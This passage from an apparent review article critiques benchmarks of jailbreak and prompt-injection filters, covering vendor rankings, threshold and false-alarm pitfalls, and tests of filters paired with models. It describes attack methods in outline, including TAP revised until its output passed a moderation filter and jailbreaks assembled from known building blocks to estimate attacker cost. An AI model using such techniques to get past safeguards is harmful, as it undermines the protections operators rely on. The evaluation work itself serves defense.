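| BERT | 92% | 0.5% | 75% | 3.1% |
| DeBERTa | 96% | 0.4% | 91% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 | 86% | 0.3% | 76% | 1.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73% | 0.8% | 50% | 2.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 92% | 1.9% | 94% | 5.2% |
| Protect AI detector | 22% | 0.6% | 55% | 1.5% |

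(The researchers didn't train the last three, so for those rows the two groups are just different sets of prompts.)

DeBERTa's F1 fell from 0.97 on the first test to 0.67 on the other collections, but much of the drop comes from the smaller share of attacks among the prompts, which was 16% in the first test and 3.5% in the other collections. If the share had been 16% in both, F1 would have fallen only to about 0.88.

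DeBERTa still did well on the other collections, catching almost as many attacks as Granite Guardian with fewer false alarms and a small fraction of the memory. Zizzo and colleagues conclude that either the public collections cover the range of real attacks, in which case a small classifier is enough, or they are too narrow to show the advantages of larger models. The second explanation seems at least as likely. The other collections came from new sources, but they contain many role-play jailbreaks of a kind also found in the training data, so their attacks did not necessarily use new techniques.

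The random forest lost about a third of its recall, as one would expect of a filter that has learned words rather than meaning. But it almost never blocked a harmless prompt, so it could still serve as an extra check that takes little compute.

The results for the two commercial services contain errors. Microsoft's service has identical scores on both groups of prompts, including an accuracy of 98.3%. That score is impossible for the first group, because the attacks the service missed would limit accuracy to about 93% even without other mistakes. OpenAI's service is reported to have caught 17% of the attacks in one group, 7% in the other and 85% in the two combined, but the combined rate must fall between the other two. Readers can check the study's results for the open models by rerunning them, but they may no longer have access to the same versions of the commercial services.

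IBM also makes Granite Guardian, which had the highest F1 of the defenses that the researchers did not train themselves. The code is public and the simple classifiers compare well with IBM's own product, so there is little sign of bias. But Granite Guardian's developers may have trained it on some of the same public collections.

### Rankings that vendors publish

Vendors also publish comparisons as part of their marketing. For example, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Detection* (El Qadi, 2025), a NeuralTrust blog post updated in October 2026, compares the company's own firewall with services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

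| Test | NeuralTrust | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, archived jailbreaks caught | 94.9% | 92.0% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| JailbreakBench, plain harmful requests caught | 95.0% | 90.0% | 69.0% | 65.0% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests caught | 63.7% | 67.8% | 54.0% | 35.5% |
| XSTest, safe prompts blocked | 19.6% | 11.6% | 26.0% | 28.0% |

NeuralTrust comes first in the two JailbreakBench tests and second to Google in the others. The post acknowledges this and recommends looking for independent evidence. But it also calls the two tests that NeuralTrust wins the most predictive of the risks companies face, without giving supporting data.

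Anyone can get the public prompts, but outsiders can't check the 0.72% false-alarm rate that the post also cites for 122,185 prompts from NeuralTrust's own customers. The post gives no thresholds. All the products ran at default settings, and NeuralTrust combined two of its detectors for the plain harmful requests.

NeuralTrust caught 5 percentage points more of those requests than Google, but also blocked 8 points more of the safe prompts in XSTest. Its default threshold may simply be lower. Google's service has three threshold settings, so a customer could change its result without changing products. The 5-point gap is five prompts out of 100 and could be due to chance, unlike the gaps of 26 points to Amazon and 30 points to Microsoft.

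The post describes the testing inconsistently. It says that all the products were tested in the same week, but also that the Amazon and Microsoft results come from July versions and the other two from October. It also says that at 10 million prompts a month, the 12-point lead over Amazon on archived jailbreaks means about 1.2 million fewer missed attacks. That would be true only if all 10 million prompts were attacks. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the difference would be about 1,200.

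The same pattern appears in the AI Guardrails Index, in which the vendor Guardrails AI compared 24 systems. Waibl and colleagues note that the vendor's own products top most of the categories. Such results don't prove that either company cheated, because a vendor naturally builds its product for the attacks it considers important and then tests for those attacks, so even an honest test can favor its product.

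### Default settings

Testing every product at its default settings favors ready-to-use products over those whose vendors expect customers to do much of the configuration. *GenAI Guardrails*, by the consultancy Wavestone, found two broad types of product, those that work well immediately but allow little customization and those that are flexible but often perform poorly until the customer has put considerable work into them.

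In Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, Guardrails AI and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails marked every prompt as malicious, while LLM Guard, one of the two products that Palit and Woods considered best, marked every prompt as harmless. A filter that gives every prompt the same verdict was probably running with settings that didn't suit the test, so these results are weak evidence of what the products can do.

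NeMo is a toolkit that runs on whatever language model the customer connects to it. In the IBM study, a filter modeled on NeMo used Vicuna, an open model from 2023, and a strict policy that, among other things, banned any message containing code. It blocked about 63% of the harmless prompts in the second group. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested NeMo with GPT-3.5, which blocked 19% of that study's harmless prompts. Neither figure can be called NeMo's false-alarm rate, because the two studies used different models and different prompts.

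### Products built for different threats

Mariaccia and colleagues compared five specialized products, of which only Lakera Guard was closed, with six general-purpose models. They simply asked the general-purpose models whether each prompt was harmful. All six ranked above every specialized product. GPT-4 came first, but it had some advantage because the researchers had also used it to help label the prompts.

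Their score gives a quarter of the weight to plain harmful requests caught, a quarter to jailbreaks caught and half to harmless prompts passed. LLM Guard caught 80% of the jailbreaks and almost none of the plain requests. The main results table swaps these two columns, as the breakdown by category shows. The researchers ran LLM Guard as a jailbreak detector, so one would expect it to let plain requests through.

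If the score left out plain requests and gave jailbreaks half the weight, LLM Guard would rise from ninth place to fourth of 11, ahead of three of the general models. Mariaccia and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that real applications face both threats. That is a good reason not to rely on LLM Guard's jailbreak detector alone, but it doesn't show that the detector is bad at detecting jailbreaks.

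Even the new ranking may overrate LLM Guard, because the score used only ordinary harmless prompts. Jailbreak detectors often block harmless requests placed inside a jailbreak wrapper. At its default policy, Lakera Guard caught 95% of the jailbreaks used by Waibl and colleagues but also blocked 82% of the harmless requests in wrappers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, asked only whether a prompt was harmful, caught 90% of the jailbreaks and blocked 16% of the wrapped harmless requests.

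Whether the 82% are mistakes depends on the customer's policy. Waibl and colleagues label a prompt by what it asks for, so a cooking question inside a jailbreak counts as harmless. A bank may prefer to block anyone who tries a jailbreak, whatever they ask, and would count most of those alarms as correct. However, Lakera also blocked 20% of plainly harmless prompts with no wrapper, which is hard to defend under any policy. In the same tests, Lakera caught 96% of prompt injections and blocked 14% of harmless prompts, while the smaller filter PIGuard caught 92% and blocked 0.3%.

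Content filters also have different policies. Microsoft's Azure content filter caught 53% of the harmful requests overall, in a single run that Waibl and colleagues call only indicative. It caught at least 90% of requests about hate speech, sexual content and self-harm, but only 13% of those about privacy and 7% of those about hacking.

### Products that change between tests

A vendor can change a hosted product at any time without telling its customers. Of the nine closed products in Palit and Woods's survey, only Lakera had a known update schedule, and it updated daily.

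Lakera's results on Deepset, a public collection of prompt injections, differ widely between studies. Palit and Woods found that it caught 71% of the attacks. Waibl and colleagues report an average of 95.6% over Deepset and one other collection, so Lakera must have caught at least 91% of the attacks in Deepset, even if it caught everything in the other collection.

Lakera may have improved its detector, made its default policy stricter or trained on the public collection, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which of these happened. False-alarm rates would help, but Waibl and colleagues' main results also give only an average for these, 14.4%. In the earlier test, Lakera blocked 0.7% of Deepset's harmless prompts.

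A firewall's test score can change even when the product hasn't. When Waibl and colleagues repeated their test of harmful requests after about six months, the share that Lakera caught had fallen by 1.2 percentage points, and the share that OpenAI's moderation service caught had barely changed. The largest changes were a gain of 9 points for ThinkGuard and a loss of 6.5 for ShieldGemma. Both are open models that the researchers ran on rented servers, so the likely cause is a change in how they ran the test. An outsider testing a hosted product can't distinguish such changes from an update by the vendor.

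## A vendor's comparison at matched false-alarm rates

In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tried to compare products at the same false-alarm rates instead of at their default settings. They are engineers at Constellation Network, which sells Gate AI, the detector they tested. They scored it on 12,111 prompts from 16 public collections and compared the results with figures others had published for rival products, which they did not run themselves. They have a stake in the result, but they explain their method in enough detail for readers to check much of it.

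### What a missing threshold can hide

Goehausen and Sousa set out to fix two faults in published scores. In the first, a developer tries many thresholds on each test set and reports the best score for each. A customer can't tune thresholds this way because real prompts arrive without labels. In the second, the developer doesn't disclose the threshold or the false-alarm rate it produces. Rivals' published results included the false-alarm rate less often than any other measure Goehausen and Sousa looked for.

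An invented example shows why this matters. Two filters judge 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts at three settings.

| Harmless prompts blocked | Attacks caught by filter A | Attacks caught by filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 80 | 60 |
| 50 (5%) | 84 | 84 |
| 100 (10%) | 86 | 95 |

A company that can tolerate only 1% false alarms would catch 20 more attacks with A than with B, even if B's vendor advertises that it catches 95% of attacks and A's vendor advertises 80%. Comparing the filters at the same false-alarm rate keeps the company from choosing B based on the advertised figures. The better filter still depends on which rate the company can tolerate, because A catches more attacks at 1% and B catches more at 10%.

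Real filters can catch far fewer attacks when the false-alarm limit gets stricter. In *PromptShield*, cutting PromptGuard's false-alarm rate from about 3% to 1% lowered the share of attacks it caught from 22.8% to 12.8%.

### One threshold for all 16 collections

Goehausen and Sousa scored Gate by five-fold cross-validation. They then picked the threshold with the best F1 among those that blocked at most 1% of all the harmless prompts, and applied it to every collection. They write that they chose 1% because users start to ignore alarms above roughly that rate, but they cite no evidence for this.

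They also report results at a threshold of 0.5, which gives the best F1 when there is no limit on false alarms.

| Threshold | Average | F1 | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% false alarms | pooled | 97.4% | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| At most 1% false alarms | per collection | 95.7% | 92.7% | 0.9% |
| Best F1 (0.5) | pooled | 98.7% | 98.9% | 4.2% |
| Best F1 (0.5) | per collection | 98.4% | 98.3% | 4.4% |

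With the limit in place, Gate ranked first on eight collections, second on three and third on one. Among the rest, it came fourth, fifth and seventh on three, and on HarmBench it was 4.6 points behind over 317 prompts, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026), the post announcing the results, is therefore too generous in saying that Gate either had no comparable rival or was within statistical noise of the leader on the collections where it did not place in the top three.

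### Why F1 rewards blocking too much

As in the test by Palit and Woods, F1 looks impressive partly because most of the prompts are attacks. A filter that blocks everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to *p*, the share of attacks, so its F1 is 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*). Goehausen and Sousa put this baseline at 84.4%, which means

*p* = 0.844 ÷ (2 − 0.844) = 0.73.

About 8,850 of the prompts are therefore attacks and 3,260 are harmless. An F1 of 84% means little here, because a filter that blocks every prompt gets 84.44%. In one of the report's own checks, Constellation Network retrained the final classifier on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could learn nothing useful, and it got the same F1.

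A high share of attacks also affects which threshold looks best. If *r* is the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

F1 = 2*rp* ÷ (*rp* + *p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is 0.73, false alarms have little effect on F1, so F1 is higher at the threshold of 0.5 even though that threshold blocks four times as many harmless prompts. On a service where 1% of prompts are attacks, the same error rates give a higher F1 at the stricter threshold (0.65, compared with 0.32 at 0.5). The 1% limit on false alarms is therefore the most useful part of the method, because choosing by F1 alone would have led to a threshold that suits very few real services.

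### Pooled and per-collection averages

Gate caught 95.4% of attacks in the pooled average, which weights every prompt equally, but 92.7% when every collection was weighted equally, because it did worst on some of the smaller collections. At the 1% setting, its F1 was 80.2% on BIPIA and 74.6% on ILION-Bench, a test of whether AI agents' actions are authorized. The two supply only 525 of the 12,111 prompts, so they hardly affect the pooled score.

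Neither average predicts performance on a particular company's traffic. The pooled weights mostly reflect a limit on how many prompts Goehausen and Sousa took from each collection, since eight of the 16 supply exactly 1,000.

Gate's poor result on ILION-Bench comes from missed attacks, though Constellation Network attributes it to too many alarms. At the 1% setting, Gate raised only about 33 false alarms in total, and 23 of them came from two collections of harmless prompts, leaving about ten for everything else. With so few false alarms, an F1 of 74.6% means Gate missed roughly 40% of the attacks in ILION-Bench.

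### The comparison with Lakera Guard

For the head-to-head comparisons, Goehausen and Sousa replaced Gate's single threshold with a separate one for each collection, set so that Gate blocked the same share of harmless prompts as the rival had in its published test. They then compared the scores.

The main competitor is Lakera Guard. The scores below are F1, except in the last two rows, which show the share of harmless prompts allowed through.

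| Collection | Gate | Lakera | Gate's false-alarm rate | Lakera's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 88.7% | 82.3% | matched | 0.7% |
| ILION-Bench | 83.9% | 80.9% | matched | 29.5% |
| GenTel, goal hijacking | 99.5% | 69.3% | assumed 1% | about 7% |
| GenTel, jailbreaks | 98.5% | 86.8% | assumed 1% | about 7% |
| GenTel, prompt leaking | 99.5% | 96.2% | assumed 1% | about 7% |
| NotInject | 97.3% | 87.6% | not matched | 12.4% |
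| WildGuard, harmless part | 98.6% | 82.6% | not matched | 17.4% |

Goehausen and Sousa conclude that Gate does at least as well as Lakera on the only two rows that they could match properly.

On Deepset, the figures from Palit and Woods imply that Lakera caught 186 of 263 attacks and blocked 3 of 399 harmless prompts. Gate's F1 implies that it caught about 212 attacks with the same number of false alarms. Gate's lead is probably too large to be chance, but three false alarms are too few to match the false-alarm rates closely, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.2%.

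The ILION-Bench result is weaker. Chitan (2026), in *ILION*, built the test to judge whether an AI agent's proposed action falls within its assigned role. Many of the harmless actions, such as authorized bulk exports, deliberately resemble attacks. Chitan describes sending Lakera each proposed action and the event that prompted it, but not the role that determined the right answer, so Lakera's false-alarm rate of 29.5% may be partly due to missing information. Few companies would run a filter with that many false alarms, so a slight lead at that rate matters little.

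The 3-point gap could also be due to chance. Goehausen and Sousa give a confidence interval for Gate on this collection, from 83.7% to 85.4%, but it is far too narrow. Chitan scored Lakera on 380 scenarios, so Goehausen and Sousa repeatedly drew 380 of Gate's 400 results and recorded how much the score varied. Any two such samples are almost identical, so their scores barely differ. An ordinary interval for a test of this size would be six to eight points wide. Lakera's score has a similar uncertainty, which Goehausen and Sousa don't account for.

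For their main results they used a better method, bootstrapping. They drew 10,000 new samples of the original size, allowing prompts to repeat, and took the middle 95% of the scores. This measures how much the score depends on which prompts a collection happens to contain, but not how the detector would do on a different collection.

### The assumed 1%

The three GenTel rows come from *GenTel-Safe* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study by another developer of injection detectors. The study reported Lakera's precision and recall but not its false-alarm rate, so Goehausen and Sousa set Gate's false-alarm rate to 1%.

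They could have calculated it. Li and colleagues used equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, and on such a set the false-alarm rate is

recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision.

For prompt leaking (tricking a model into revealing its hidden instructions), this gives 0.994 × 0.069 ÷ 0.931, or about 7%. The other two rows also give about 7%.

At that rate, even a filter that caught every attack would have an F1 of only about 96.5% on an evenly split set. Lakera scored 96.2%, so at matched rates Gate could have led by a few tenths of a point at most, instead of 3.3 points. The assumption put Gate at a disadvantage in one sense, because Gate had to catch attacks under a stricter false-alarm limit than Lakera, and fewer false alarms are useful. But it left the two filters at different false-alarm rates, which matching was supposed to prevent. The choice of threshold can't explain the result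 for goal hijacking, where the attacker replaces the model's task with another, because Lakera caught only 57% of those attacks despite its higher false-alarm rate.

The share of attacks among the prompts also differed, and a larger share raises F1. Gate's results imply at most about 3,300 harmless prompts across all 16 collections, and NotInject, WildGuard, Deepset, BIPIA and ILION-Bench supply more than 1,950 of them. That leaves too few for the three GenTel samples to be half harmless, so those samples must contain a larger share of attacks than the set on which Li and colleagues tested Lakera. If four-fifths of the prompts had been attacks, Lakera's error rates on prompt leaking would have given it an F1 of 98.8%.

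### Which rivals appear

The matched comparisons with other rivals are also selective. Goehausen and Sousa went down the list of rivals from the highest score and chose the first one that had a published false-alarm rate and for which changing the threshold improved Gate's score. If no rival met both conditions, they left the comparison out.

They disclose this rule in a note under the results, but it means readers never see a comparison in which matching made Gate look worse. On Deepset, for instance, the rule resulted in a comparison with Vigil, an open product with an F1 of 61.5%, which Gate beat by 30 points. The leading rival on that collection had scored 88.0%.

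On BIPIA, the change of threshold reversed the result. Gate scored 80.2% at its ordinary threshold, behind the 88.0% of a filter from *JavelinGuard*. That filter had raised no false alarms, so Goehausen and Sousa moved Gate's threshold to the most favorable point at which it raised none either, and its score rose to 91.9%. (The rival's 88.0% is an average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless prompts. For attacks alone it would be about 87.4%.)

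The set contains only 67 attacks and 58 harmless prompts. Gate went from catching about 45 attacks to catching 57, and the rival caught 52, so Gate leads by about five prompts. A filter that blocks none of the 58 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

### Thresholds chosen on the scored prompts

Goehausen and Sousa had to know which BIPIA prompts were harmless to set Gate's threshold, and they then scored Gate on the same prompts. They call this "double-dipping" and concede that it slightly overstates Gate's scores. The effect is probably modest on Deepset but could be larger on a collection as small as BIPIA, where the highest-scoring harmless prompt alone determines the threshold. The rivals got no such adjustment because their published thresholds were already fixed. Goehausen and Sousa therefore use the per-collection tuning they criticize, although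 only in the head-to-head comparisons.

They write that the main results don't have this problem because they chose the global threshold on separate data. But as they describe the method, they searched for the threshold using the scores of the same 12,111 prompts. This probably improves their results only slightly, since a single threshold can't be fitted closely to so many prompts. However, they chose the threshold to produce the pooled false-alarm rate of 1.0%, and they didn't confirm that rate on new data. They also never give the threshold's value in the text or tables, even though undisclosed settings are one of the faults they set out to fix.

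They do give the threshold that produced the best F1 in each of the five folds, without the limit on false alarms: 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65. They describe these as tightly clustered, but the values span 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 was between 98.5% and 98.7% in every fold, so it barely depends on the threshold here. Shire and Kim found the same with an even wider range. The false-alarm rate may depend on the threshold much more. Gate blocks 4.2% of harmless prompts at 0.50 and would block at least as many at 0.20.

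A better procedure is to choose the threshold on one set of harmless prompts and measure the false-alarm rate on another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) does this for detectors that read a model's internal activity, once with prompts from the Dolly collection and once with prompts from real users. It sets the threshold on 200 Dolly prompts, so a 1% limit allows only two false alarms. The rate on new prompts may therefore be quite different, but measuring it on separate prompts reveals the difference.

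### Training on the collections in the test

Gate's largest advantage is probably its training. In each round of cross-validation, Gate trained on about four-fifths of every collection and was tested on the rest, while some of its rivals had not been trained on any of the collections.

Goehausen and Sousa flag the scores that rivals published for their own products and treat them as upper bounds, because the rivals may have trained on the test collections. By that standard, every score for Gate is also an upper bound. Li and colleagues, by contrast, kept their benchmark out of their own detector's training data, and the detector still beat Gate by 0.1 points on the GenTel jailbreaks.

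The advantage could be especially large on NotInject. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, created its 339 harmless prompts by having a language model write sentences around words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". They didn't train their own filter on these prompts because they considered that unfair. Gate trained on about 270 of them in each round, all labeled harmless and written in the same way, so it could have learned to recognize the style. Constellation Network nevertheless presents Gate's low false-alarm rate on NotInject as evidence of how it treats legitimate users. That rate is 2.06% in the announcement and 2.7% in the report, which is dated a day later.

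Matching false-alarm rates does not correct for differences in what detectors were trained on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compared fifteen detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1%, with thresholds also chosen on the scored prompts. PIGuard, whose training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2% of those in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% there and 38% on BIPIA. It was trained on text that resembles what agents read, but not on data from any of the tests.

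Goehausen and Sousa also ran the leave-one-dataset-out test, which partly removes Gate's advantage. Constellation Network announced a pooled F1 of 94.6%, compared with 97.4% in the main test, and described the drop as a few points. But Gate made about 440 errors in the main test, and an F1 of 94.6% corresponds to more than 900, over twice as many.

It isn't clear what kind of mistakes these were. The same F1 could mean that recall fell from 95% to 90% while false alarms stayed at 1%, or that recall held steady while false alarms rose to about 17%, a difference that would matter a lot to a customer.

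Even this test may understate the drop, because the company retrained only the classifier that makes the final decision, and earlier parts of Gate could still have learned from the collection that was left out. The three GenTel sets also have the same makers and combine attack templates with harmful requests in a similar way, so Gate still trains on similar data when one of them is left out.

Goehausen and Sousa ran another form of cross-validation that keeps near-identical prompts together, so that Gate can't train on one and be tested on the other. It groups prompts by overlapping strings of five characters, and they acknowledge that this method would miss heavily paraphrased copies. They don't state how much the score changed.

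The vendor also lists a paraphrase check among its tests, describing it as a way to set a limit on how much the detector's last stage relies on surface wording. It gives no result for this check, so the report provides no evidence on whether Gate would give a reworded attack the same verdict.

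## Filters tested together with the models they protect

Goehausen and Sousa scored Gate and competing filters only on their verdicts. In a working product, a prompt that gets past the filter may still fail to produce a harmful answer, and a second filter may catch the answer if it does. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI policy research organization GovAI, lists monitoring as one of five safeguards, along with filtering a model's training data, safety training, limits on who can use the model, and tests before release.

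### From a miss to a harmful answer

Suppose that 1,000 harmful prompts reach a service. The input filter misses 200 of them, the model answers 60 of those harmfully, and the output filter misses 15 of the 60 answers. The input filter's miss rate is 20%, but only 1.5% of the prompts get a harmful answer back to the user. In general,

success rate = *a* × *b* × *c*,

where *a* is the share of prompts that pass the input filter, *b* the share of those that the model answers harmfully, and *c* the share of those answers that the output filter misses.

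Researchers have to measure each share on what the previous stage let through. A model that refuses 90% of harmful prompts may refuse far fewer of the ones the filter missed, because both may recognize blunt requests and overlook indirect ones. Karne's results suggest this, since Qwen3Guard at first missed most of the indirect requests that one model would answer. Conversely, a prompt can be so heavily disguised that the filter misses it and the model can't understand it either, as with Mistral-7B and the ciphers in SORRY-Bench.

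### Published jailbreaks against seven models

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models and filters together. The study was led from CISPA, a German research center for information security. The researchers merged five public collections and removed requests that overlapped in meaning, which left 417 harmful requests. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, such as a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology.

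They tested seven models with ten published jailbreak methods, though not every method on every model. Five of the models were small and open, and the other two were GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful. The six filters were OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, Meta's PromptGuard, InjecGuard, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 acting as a filter, and GradSafe. GradSafe reads only prompts and looks for patterns in a language model's gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the model.

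For Mistral-7B, the paper reports how often an attack both got past a prompt filter and produced a harmful answer. Without a filter, the TAP attack succeeded 98% of the time and ReNeLLM 85%. The last column gives the share of plain harmless prompts that each filter blocked.

| Filter on the prompt | TAP succeeds | ReNeLLM succeeds | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 28% | 53% | 5% |
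| Llama Guard | 12% | 10% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 71% | 17% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 11% | 82% | 12% |
| o3 | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 2% | 100% |

Most of the filters greatly reduced the success of at least one attack, but their ranking depends on the attack. GradSafe stopped most TAP prompts but hardly any ReNeLLM prompts, while InjecGuard did the reverse. Researchers who tested only one of these attacks would have recommended a different filter depending on which attack they chose.

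An output filter can catch some of the attacks that a prompt filter misses. OpenAI's service missed 66% of the ReNeLLM prompts when it checked only the prompt, but only 25% of the exchanges went undetected when it also checked Mistral's answers. For TAP, checking the answers too lowered the undetected share only from 29% to 28%.

### What the false alarms reveal

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried. That conclusion is trivially true because they included PromptGuard, which also flagged every harmless prompt. PromptGuard blocked far fewer harmless inputs in *PromptShield*, so the two studies probably ran the filter or counted its labels differently.

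The results for o3 are better evidence. For every combination of attack and model, at most 9% of exchanges got past it, and it passed 86% of the harmless prompts. However, Xin and colleagues measured false alarms only on plain harmless requests, so o3 may have been reacting partly to the jailbreak wrapping. Bassani and Sanchez found several filters that did this.

Llama Guard offers a cheaper compromise. It caught 96% of the plain harmful requests and took about 0.03 seconds per exchange, compared with 7.2 seconds and almost one cent for o3. For a service with a million exchanges a day, o3 would cost about $9,600 a day. (The paper's text gives the delays in milliseconds, but its table gives them in seconds, which is much more plausible for a reasoning model.)

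The false-alarm rates are uncertain because a chart in the paper implies about 10% for Llama Guard and 2% for GradSafe, while the table lists 6% and 12%. All these rates are also probably higher than they would be for a general chatbot, since the harmless prompts share their topics with harmful ones.

### Undetected is not the same as successful

For most combinations, the paper reports only a "pass rate", the share of attacks that neither check detected. This rate includes undetected attacks that the model refused, even though those attacks failed.

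The success rate with a filter in place must lie within limits set by two other numbers. If *s* is the success rate without a filter and *u* is the undetected share, then

the larger of 0 and *s* + *u* − 1 ≤ success with the filter ≤ the smaller of *s* and *u*.

The table applies this to TAP with OpenAI's service checking both prompts and answers.

| Model | Success without a filter | Undetected | Possible success with the filter |
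|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31% | 39% | 0–31% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 35% | 0–35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 38% | 4–38% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 28% | 26–28% |

For Mistral, which almost never refused, the pass rate is a good estimate of how often attacks succeeded. For Llama 2, the filter may have stopped every successful attack or none. The paper highlights cells like Llama 2's in red because the pass rate is higher than the original success rate, but a filter can't make attacks succeed more often.

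Xin and colleagues also suggest that successful jailbreaks of the Llama models are stealthier, because more attacks on those models go undetected. But refusals could explain much of the difference in detection, since the Llama models refused most of the attacks and a refusal contains nothing harmful for an output filter to detect.

Some of the published figures contradict each other. Llama Guard is reported to have caught 92% of the ReNeLLM prompts sent to GPT-4 Turbo, which leaves at most 8% that could have passed both checks, but the reported figure is 21%. Such errors make small differences between figures unreliable, though they can't explain the broad pattern.

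### An attacker who watches the filter

Most of these attacks were designed to defeat a model without considering any filter in front of it. In a final experiment, Xin and colleagues changed TAP, an attack that revises its prompts over several rounds, so that it counted an attempt as successful only if the output also passed OpenAI's moderation service, and otherwise kept revising.

Without a filter, the attack success rate against Mistral-7B was 97.6%. With the filter in place, the ordinary version of the attack succeeded 28.4% of the time and the adapted version 88.3%, so adapting the attack cut the filter's apparent benefit from 69 percentage points to 9. Fixed test sets underestimate how often attackers succeed when they adapt to a defense.

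The researchers see the result as support for filters, because filters make jailbreaks take more work. The added work was small, though, since the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4 and a program carried them out. The experiment covers one attack, one model and one filter. Anyone can query that filter for free, so an attacker facing a private filter might need more rounds. A stronger filter might also resist the attack better.

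### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on December 1, 2026. Its launch article, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), describes a test of what a motivated person could get from each model. The index combines five evaluations:

- FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA and Iris Safety-AA, which are versions of public evaluations
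- OR-Bench-AA, based on the collection of harmless prompts that look harmful
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, which the firm developed to test whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques

The first edition covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as cyberattacks, self-harm, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgment or context. As with HarmBench, this makes the labels harder to dispute but leaves borderline requests untested.

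The score is a weighted mean of two rates, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. Refusals get more weight because the harms are severe. The choice of weight can change the ranking. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. With an arithmetic mean, A ranks above B only if refusals get more than about 74% of the weight. A hospital's public chatbot and a tool for security researchers could reasonably want different weights, so a buyer should look at the two rates separately.

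The launch article also distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the service's API, the interface that software uses to send prompts. Both have the same effect for the person asking, but a company that uses the same model through another provider might not get the same blocks.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. This is reasonable for measuring misuse, because people can leave out the filter when they download a model but not when they use a closed service.

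The comparison doesn't show whether closed models have better safety training, since filters may account for much of their resistance to attacks. It also doesn't show how safe an open model would be in a product with its own filter. In the CISPA study, TAP succeeded against Mistral-7B 98% of the time without a filter and 12% of the time when Llama Guard screened the prompts. Under the index's rules for open models, only results without a filter, like the 98%, would count. A company choosing a model for a chatbot would need to test it with the filter it plans to use, including on harmless requests.

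Ubicloud, a cloud company, uses a different rule in its safety score. If a provider blocks a prompt before the model receives it, Ubicloud leaves that prompt out of the model's score and reports the block separately.

The counting rule can change which system ranks first. In an invented example, a closed service receives 100 harmful prompts. Its filter blocks 60, and its model refuses 30 of the other 40 and answers 10. Artificial Analysis would count the blocked prompts as refusals, giving 90 out of 100, or 90%. Ubicloud would leave them out, giving 30 out of 40, or 75%. An open model that refuses 80 of the same 100 prompts without a filter scores 80% under both rules, so it ranks below the closed service under Artificial Analysis's rule and above it under Ubicloud's.

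Ubicloud's rule comes closer to measuring the model alone, but it is also biased. The filter probably removes the most obvious prompts, which the model would have been most likely to refuse, so the closed model's 75% comes from a harder set of prompts than the open model's 80%. A fair comparison of the models would require running both without filters, which outsiders usually can't do with a closed service.

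### What a reliable jailbreak costs

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures safeguards by estimating how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field. The five fields were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each.

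The researchers collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and adapted them because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared prompts. A program combined the blocks at random into 1,000 candidates, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

Testing every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each on eight requests per field. Candidates that worked on at least half of these advanced to 24 new requests, and only those that again worked on at least half advanced to the full 72.

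The table gives the results as of the week of July 13, 2026. A candidate counts if it was universal in at least one field.

| Model | Random candidates that worked (of 1,000) | Tester's candidates that worked (of 500) | Estimated cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

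The simplest version of the cost calculation is

average cost = cost of testing one candidate ÷ share of candidates that work.

By this formula, the figures imply a cost of about $4 per candidate for Grok and $5 for Gemini. These costs are approximate because the full calculation also corrects for redundant candidates. Any such estimate includes the price of using the model, so if a company raised its prices and changed nothing else, its model would appear harder to break.

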